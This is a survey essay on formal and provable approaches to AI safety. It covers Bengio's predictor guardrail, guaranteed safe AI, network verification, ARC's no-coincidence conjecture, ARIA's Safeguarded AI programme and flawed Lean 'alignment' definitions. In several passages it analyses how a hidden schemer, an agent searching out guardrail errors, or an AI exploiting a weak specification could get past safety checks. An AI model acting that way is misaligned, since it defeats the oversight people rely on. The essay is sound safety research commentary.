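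The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm needs many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, the guardrail protects users of a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 crucial replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

An appendix puts this geometrically, treating a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension for each question the predictor can answer, typically an astronomical number. It proves that if all directions are equally likely, very few point towards one particular kind of harm. Even with only 10,000 dimensions, 100 of which matter for the harm, those 100 account on average for 1% of the squared error, and the chance that they account for at least 5% is below 10⁻⁸⁹. But for predictors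 in general, the appendix assumes without proof that dangerous ones are exponentially rare.

That assumption is the weakest part of the argument. Errors in a neural network tend to come in groups. A network that has failed to learn that flattery can harm a vulnerable person will make the same mistake in all 10,000 replies. If one predictor in 100 has failed to learn this, the dangerous share is about 1%. The paper calls its figure only illustrative and warns that dangerous predictors can be far more common if harmful errors lie in directions that the objective barely penalises.

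Nobody can measure *R* or *C* directly, either. Random networks almost never score well, so nobody can collect a sample of them from the high-scoring bands that matter. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute the claim that *R* is small, but failing to find them would not confirm it. The title of LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work, is therefore a much stronger claim than the theorem supports.

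The paper also gives a simpler result that doesn't assume *C* is small. With enough computing power, the system becomes as safe as the exact posterior behind the same guardrail. This still assumes that the exact posterior is safe over a whole deployment, which may not hold. A thousand answers that each raise the log-odds of *H* by 0.01 could together raise them by 10, turning a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%.

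### Self-fulfilling predictions and hidden knowledge

Bengio and colleagues reply to two well-known objections to any predictor of this kind. One is that publishing a prediction can change the outcome. They treat each published answer as an action and use the Predictor to predict its effects. The system then looks for a probability *q* that the Predictor would still give if *q* were published.

Several values of *q* may be honest, in the sense that the risk equals *q* once *q* is announced. Suppose that announcing a 5% chance of a bank's collapse would keep depositors calm, so that the risk stays at 5%, while announcing 90% would start a run and make the risk 90%. Both announcements would be honest. The paper leaves the choice to the program around the Predictor, which must follow explicit, audited rules and may prefer the less harmful option. If no honest *q* exists, the program can announce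 the figure that comes closest to being honest. This is sensible, but since honesty does not always determine the answer, someone has to write the rules for choosing one.

The other objection is that a model may contain information that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the task of extracting it *eliciting latent knowledge*. In the proposed design, a component called the Explainer generates plain-language statements that bear on a question, and the Predictor estimates the probability that each is true. The final answer uses these estimates, so the explanation has to contribute to it. Training penalises a pleasant explanation that doesn't support its conclusion.

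The paper acknowledges that this solves only part of the problem, because a network could hold beliefs that it can't express in words. It argues that the guarantee still holds because a hidden schemer inside the network would have to make many coordinated errors, and predictors that do so are rare. Like the theorem, this argument assumes that rarity without proving it.

### From true answers to safe actions

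Truthful answers help a great deal when a careful person asks the questions and makes the decisions, but they do not by themselves make actions safe. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the programme "fails to think through the consequences of success". If somebody builds an excellent predictor, others will want to connect it to machines that act. Introducing a 2026 interview with Bengio, Robert Wiblin says the demand for agents had been the biggest practical objection to the programme, and that Bengio now believes the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The theorem doesn't show this, because the paper expressly excludes agents built on top of the Predictor, along with hostile queries, misuse, honest mistakes, a rigged prior or dataset, and interactions between several predictors.

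The exclusion of honest mistakes matters most once an agent starts searching for plans. Suppose the guardrail wrongly clears only one harmful plan in 100,000. If a planner proposes a million harmful plans, about ten will get through, and if it then picks the plan that best serves its goal, it may well pick one of those. This can happen without any coordination or deception in the Predictor, because the search finds the scattered errors. Other researchers would require a formal proof about each plan instead of an estimate.

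The definition of harm, *H*, also matters more when the system is an agent. Bengio and colleagues write that defining *H* well enough to withstand optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", and that they don't need a perfect *H* because it affects only the guardrail. That is reasonable for a system that answers a person's questions. But if *H* is "somebody dies", an agent's plan can pass a perfectly truthful guardrail and still leave everybody destitute, as long as nobody dies.

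Finally, the guardrail counts silence as safe. But a patient may die if a doctor urgently needs the dose of an antidote and gets no answer because the same information could help a poisoner.

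## Safety proofs for AI systems that are actually built

The guardrail around Bengio's Predictor only estimates how dangerous an answer is. A stricter guardrail would block every action that doesn't come with a formal proof of safety. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes putting such guardrails on powerful computers, laboratories and weapons, and argues that nothing else can guarantee human control of an AI that surpasses people.

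In "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI," Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but the proof checker they cite is only 300 lines long. Even an AI far more intelligent than its users can't get a false theorem past a correct checker, so the users don't have to trust the AI or understand its proof.

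The basic unit of the plan is proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998. Each program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a formal specification, and the hardware runs only programs with a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. Neural networks would help to discover useful algorithms, write them as ordinary code and find the proofs.

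Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. Humans would keep control of writing the specification, with help from AI. In 2023 they considered the last two steps the hard ones.

### Model, specification and verifier

The following year, seventeen researchers, including Tegmark, Omohundro and Bengio, gave the approach a more general form and called it "guaranteed safe AI". Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define such a system as a tuple ⟨*π*, *m*, *ψ*, *V*⟩:

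- *π* is the AI's policy.
- *m* is a world model. For each state and action, it gives a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next.
- *ψ* is a safety specification, which gives each pair of a policy and a world model a number between 0 and 1.
- *V* is a verifier, an algorithm that calculates or bounds that number.

The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls within a permitted range. If *ψ* is the worst-case probability of breaking a safety rule, the certified statement is

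max *P*(the rule is broken) ≤ *ε*

where *P* ranges over all the probability distributions that *m* allows when *π* is in control, and *ε* is the risk that society has decided to accept.

Suppose a building's water tank must always contain between 10 and 100 litres. Opening a valve adds 5 litres a minute, and the residents use anything from 0 to 4 litres a minute. The model gives no odds for what they use. The controller opens the valve whenever the level is below 50 litres and closes it otherwise. If the tank starts at 50 litres, the level always stays at 46 or more and below 55:

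1. If the level is below 50, the valve is open and the level rises by 1 to 5 litres, so it ends the minute below 55.
2. If the level is 50 or more, the valve is closed and the level falls by 0 to 4 litres, so it ends the minute at 46 or more.

By induction, the probability of breaking the rule is zero. If the valve can also jam, with a probability of at most one in a million each minute, then the probability of breaking the rule within a day of 1,440 minutes is at most 0.00144, so the controller has a certificate for *ε* = 0.15% a day. Over a year the same calculation gives a bound of 53%, so the valve should be inspected regularly.

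Dalrymple and colleagues require every specification to be one that the AI can satisfy completely. Once a controller meets such a specification, further optimisation achieves nothing and it can stop, whereas a machine that maximises paperclips never reaches that point.

Dalrymple and colleagues prefer proofs to tests because a test covers only the conditions in which it is run. If a driverless car drives a million miles without a fault, its failure rate is probably low, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars. Dalrymple and colleagues also grade specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7, which encodes everything that humans might want in every context. A level 7 specification comes closest to Friendliness in Yudkowsky's sense, but nobody has written one. The rule for the water tank is at level 3, a handwritten specification of a limited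 property.

### The case against the world model

If firefighters connect a hose and draw 30 litres a minute, the tank runs dry even though the theorem about it is still true. In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt raised this objection to proofs about the physical world.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection. The first is that the guarantee can account for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *δ* at each step, a policy that provably obeys the rule for *n* steps in the model will obey it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *δ*)ⁿ. This is correct, but a strong guarantee over many steps requires a very small *δ*. If *δ* is one in 10,000 per minute, the guaranteed probability for a week (about 10,000 minutes) is only 37%. A 99% guarantee requires a *δ* of about one in a million, and no proof can establish that figure, because it depends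 on how often the real world departs from the model.

Second, they argue that an AI can carry out a complicated, dangerous plan only if accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a dangerous AI needs to predict only the results of its own plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the verifier might approve. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit.

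The third answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, because outsiders can then challenge them. But the answer doesn't show that anyone can write a good enough model for a machine that deals with whole societies.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a range of possible behaviour and proving that the system is safe across that whole range. The tank's model specifies such a range for the residents' water use. If the range is too wide, no policy can be proved safe. For example, no controller could keep the tank full if the residents could use 6 litres a minute.

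In one of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples, software for designing molecules produces only designs that are provably safe for humans. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect theory of physics would not determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Those facts have to come from data, so the proof is only as reliable as the data.

They recommend monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong, such as a sudden outflow of 30 litres, and switching to a simple backup if any appear. The backup has to suit the situation, since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

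### The case against "harm"

The other missing part is a specification for machines with broader jobs than filling a tank. An appendix to the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues offers a definition of harm. It uses a causal model, which shows what would have happened if some event had been different, and adds a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome and a *default* utility for the situation. An event causes harm if it meets two conditions:

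1. The actual outcome has a lower utility than the default.
2. Some alternative to the event would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose a medical AI chooses drug A, and the patient ends up walking with a stick, an outcome worth 0.6. Drug B would have restored normal walking, an outcome worth 0.9. If the default is 0.7, the AI has harmed the patient. If the default is 0.5, perhaps because most people with this illness end up in a wheelchair, the AI has done no harm, even though its choice and the result are the same.

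The definition is exact, but people still have to supply the utilities and the default, which contain most of the moral judgement. The paper calls it a starting point and says that applying it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

A simpler measure may not work, because a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once a capable AI optimises the proxy. Learning the specification from people is also difficult, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what someone wants.

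Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do. They also expect AI to help, for example by suggesting and criticising specifications and by finding cases where two candidate specifications give different results. Many useful specifications don't mention harm, such as a requirement that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens.

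The last reply is the strongest, because people can write such specifications now. However, the specifications only make the world harder for a hostile AI to damage, and none of them describes an AI that does good.

### Proofs about trained networks

A specification that concerns only a network's inputs and outputs needs no world model. Researchers have proved that networks meet several specifications of this kind in ACAS Xu, an experimental system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers compressed a table of advice of more than 2 gigabytes into 45 small neural networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. The five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and the five outputs are scores for carrying on, turning weakly left or right, and turning strongly left or right.

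Each neuron calculates a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or 0 if it is not. Once it is fixed which neurons are positive, the network is a linear formula and easy to analyse. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, about 10⁹⁰. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that rules out huge numbers of these combinations at once. They used it to prove that 42 of the networks never advise carrying on when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching within a certain range of distances and speeds. Reluplex also found a counterexample to a different property, an input for which one network gave advice it shouldn't have.

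These theorems apply to the trained networks themselves, not to simplified models of them. They don't prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because that also depends on the sensors, the other pilot and the physics of flight.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues studied tiny versions of the transformer networks used in chatbots. One type has a single layer and a single attention head, the component that determines how much each part of the input counts. It reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and is meant to output the largest. A computer can test all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, which proves that the model's accuracy is over 99%. For 20 numbers, the same method would take about 10³⁶ tests.

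A shorter proof has to rely on how the network works. Here the attention head concentrates on the largest number and copies it to the output. Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into proofs of different lengths. Some much shorter proofs still guaranteed over 90% accuracy, but the shortest guaranteed less than 50%. The network contains small errors that follow no pattern. A short proof can't account for each one separately, so it has to assume they combine in the worst possible way. In a large network, these assumptions would accumulate over many layers.

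### A conjecture about coincidences

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, tries to explain networks without requiring full proofs. A trained network does far better at its task than a random one, and ARC believes some structure inside it must explain why. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar general principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

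The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, published in 2025, turns the idea into a conjecture about *reversible circuits*, which rearrange the possible strings of bits without ever sending two strings to the same place. Let *C* be a reversible circuit that takes 3*n* bits to 3*n* bits. *C* has property *P* if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output that also ends in *n* zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a polynomial-time algorithm *V*, which receives a circuit *C* and a string of advice *a*, such that:

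1. for every *C* with property *P*, some *a* of length polynomial in the size of *C* makes *V*(*C*, *a*) = 1; and
2. for 99% of random reversible circuits *C*, no such *a* exists.

A random circuit here has *n*² layers of *n* gates. Each gate acts on three randomly assigned bits and applies one of the 40,320 ways of rearranging their eight possible values.

Property *P* is an outrageous coincidence because it almost never holds by chance. If *n* is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of such cases is about 1,024, and the chance of having none is around *e*⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones. The advice could point this out.

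With 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This would mean, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution there is a short proof that it has none, and most experts think that is false. To see the connection, take any circuit *D* that answers 0 or 1. Build a reversible circuit that copies *x*, *y* and *z* unchanged if *D*(*x*) = 1, and flips every bit of *z* if *D*(*x*) = 0. It has property *P* exactly when no *x* makes *D* answer 1. (ARC's footnote says the reverse, evidently by a slip.)

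The remaining 1% lets *V* accept evidence weaker than proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any pattern. Such a circuit has property *P* with probability about 37%, so *V* has to accept that structure as sufficient evidence, even though it will accept some circuits that lack the property.

Nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation of the conjecture. ARC suspects that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it, because they can't exclude a circuit that has the property by chance. Even then, somebody might find a *V* that very probably works. ARC says it would revise the statement if somebody found a trivial *V*. An earlier version, about circuits that always output 1, failed partly because *V* could try a few random inputs.

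This is the kind of precise conjecture, motivated by AI safety, that critics of Friendly AI had long asked for. It is still far from Friendliness, because even a proof would establish only that surprising behaviour in circuits has a short explanation, not that anyone can find it for a given network or that the behaviour is good.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the next steps. ARC wants to use a network's internal workings to estimate how often it will behave catastrophically, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. This caution makes sense because a dangerous network might behave well on every tested input and badly on a rare one. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of the numbers up to 2³⁰ and finds that 520 have an even number of prime factors and 480 an odd number. Sampling suggests a surplus of 4% among all the numbers. ARC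 would instead presume that the unchecked numbers balance out and count only the 40 extra cases already found, a surplus of about 0.000004%.

ARC has an efficient method for one simple type of random network. For trained networks, it has not yet fully understood any non-trivial case in which structure explains surprising behaviour. In the same post, ARC acknowledges that it has spent very little time on what such a network should be aligned *to*, which it calls the most neglected part of its research.

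### ARIA changes course

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's web page gives its budget as £59m. David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper, designed the programme and was its first director.

The original plan of early 2024 aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields, such as balancing an electricity grid, under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does. One part of the programme would build tools for writing models and proofs, a second would train specialised AI to use them, and a third would apply the results.

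In November 2025, ARIA stopped the second part shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that several successive frontier models were more capable than he had expected. He thought that general models would probably soon be able to do the work intended for the specialised AI, and that ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. ARIA redirected the £18m set aside for machine learning to the tools.

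The third part changed too. ARIA dropped its planned second round of applications in fields such as energy and logistics, and turned mainly to cybersecurity. ARIA said the programme had relied on the possibility that developers would not make dangerous, dual-use AI openly available, and that events had ruled this out. Nora Ammann then took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now aims to let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and to make society more resilient. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, many of which now communicate over the open internet. An earlier American programme had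 shown that verified software, including the seL4 operating-system core, could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even aboard a crewed helicopter. ARIA's 2026 funding call invited teams to build verified components and to attack them.

The tools should eventually also cover systems controlled by neural networks. The programme plans to use *certificates*, compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. The range from 46 to 55 litres is a certificate for the water tank, because anyone can check in two lines that the level never leaves it. One neural network might control a power grid while a second represents the certificate, and a small trusted program would check the certificate.

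ARIA's change of course was reasonable given how fast AI was advancing. A verified firewall protects people from a hostile AI as well as from human hackers. But ARIA has largely given up its original aim of making a gatekeeper the normal way to deploy powerful AI, which was the part of its plan closest to Friendly AI.

### When proofs become cheap

By late 2026, AI had made the last of Tegmark and Omohundro's four steps much easier. Fortune (2026) reports that others verified an AI solution of the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomials, by the morning after it appeared in July. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude followed in November. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, puts its length at 175,000 Lean files.

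Josh Snider argues that an AI able to work through so much mathematics might do the same for AI safety, for example by explaining billions of features in a neural network. A commenter replies that this is good news only if there is a robust form of alignment to find, and suspects there isn't.

Both overlook that no exact statement exists for "this AI is good for people". Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis exactly in 1859, so Alpöge and Claude knew what they had to prove. An AI can help people look for an equally exact statement of "good for people", but Lean can't check whether they have found the right one.

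When proofs are easy to produce, the work therefore shifts to checking the statement being proved. Nobody can or needs to read 17.4 million lines of proof, but somebody must read the final theorem and the definitions it uses. Ammann writes that the "trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme is meant to build ways to help people examine these specs and assumptions, such as displays of hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

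A proof checker is also harder to fool than a set of tests because, as ARIA notes, code has to be correct in all cases to pass it, not just in the cases somebody thought to test. But an AI can still exploit a weak specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list provably satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Most programmers would notice that omission because sorting is simple, but an omission in a specification of friendliness would be harder to notice. Muehlhauser's warning about leaving something out of the formal requirements is even more important when a machine is searching for the gap.

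### An "aligned" AI in Lean

A published formalisation already contains such mistakes. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) uses Lean to prove a standard result that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Under their theorem, an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms, such as completeness and transitivity, acts as if it were maximising expected utility. A later section applies the theorem to AI and defines a structure called "AlignedAIPreferences", whose conditions are meant to make an AI respect human preferences and avoid catastrophe.

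According to the text, the safety condition ensures that the AI will avoid choices that risk a catastrophe. In the code, the condition requires only that for any gamble *p* with some chance of catastrophe, there is a gamble *q* that the AI ranks at least as high as *p*. But *q* can be *p* itself, because every gamble ranks at least as high as itself. So every AI with complete preferences satisfies the condition, including one that ranks catastrophe above every other outcome.

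The condition on deference has a different fault, which is that the code doesn't match the text. According to the text, if humans prefer *p* to everything that they prefer *q* to, the AI should prefer *p* to *q*. This is sensible, since *p* is then at least as good as *q* by human standards. The code swaps *p* and *q* in the premise but not in the conclusion, so the AI has to favour the worse option. Suppose people rank certain extinction below everything else. Every alternative also beats whatever extinction beats, so the AI must consider extinction at least as good as every alternative. An AI whose preferences were the opposite of people's would count as aligned, and so would one that didn't care what happened.

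Jingyuan Li also says the formalisation proves that reward models learned from human choices are rational under certain conditions. The printed code states this claim as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. One of the conditions, "sufficient coverage" of people's preferences, requires only a non-empty dataset.

The axiom is also false as printed. In the code, a reward model contains a utility function and a preference relation. The relation is derived from the utility function by default, but a user can substitute another. For example, the dataset could contain a single comparison, between two different gambles, and the user could supply a relation that holds for that comparison and nothing else. This model fits the data and meets all the conditions, but its preferences are not complete, contrary to the axiom. Anyone who uses the axiom can therefore derive a contradiction and from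 it prove any statement in Lean, much as the duty to kill Mary was proved in Isabelle/HOL.

These faults don't affect the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, and each is in a line or two that a careful reader can check by hand. Lean can't find the first two, because finding them requires knowing what the author meant. The third is a risk with any added axiom, so reviewers of a machine-checked proof usually ask for a list of the axioms it uses.

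### An institute for definitions

In 2026 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Goldwasser is a Turing Award winner who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, Vaikuntanathan is a cryptographer, and Kalai left OpenAI's safety team to start the institute. RESI lists "rigorous definitions of safety objectives" first among the results it hopes for. It also wants to establish which objectives are achievable under explicit assumptions, invent mechanisms that achieve them, and determine whether the guarantees still hold when people combine these mechanisms into larger systems.

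RESI follows the example of cryptography. Codemakers used to invent ciphers, wait for somebody to break them and patch the holes. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers began to define what security means and to design schemes that provably meet the definition if certain mathematical problems are hard. Goldwasser and Silvio Micali contributed one of the central definitions. Roughly, an encryption scheme is secure if an eavesdropper with limited computing power learns nothing from the encrypted message that they couldn't have worked out without it.

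That definition applies to any message, because it doesn't depend on what the message is worth to anybody. Some safety properties, such as accepting shutdown, may be definable in a similar way. But harm and benefit depend on what people value, and cryptography offers no precedent for defining that. RESI's preliminary list of topics includes verification, incentives and cryptographic mechanisms for AI safety, all of which, like shutdown, depend less on what people value than benefit does.
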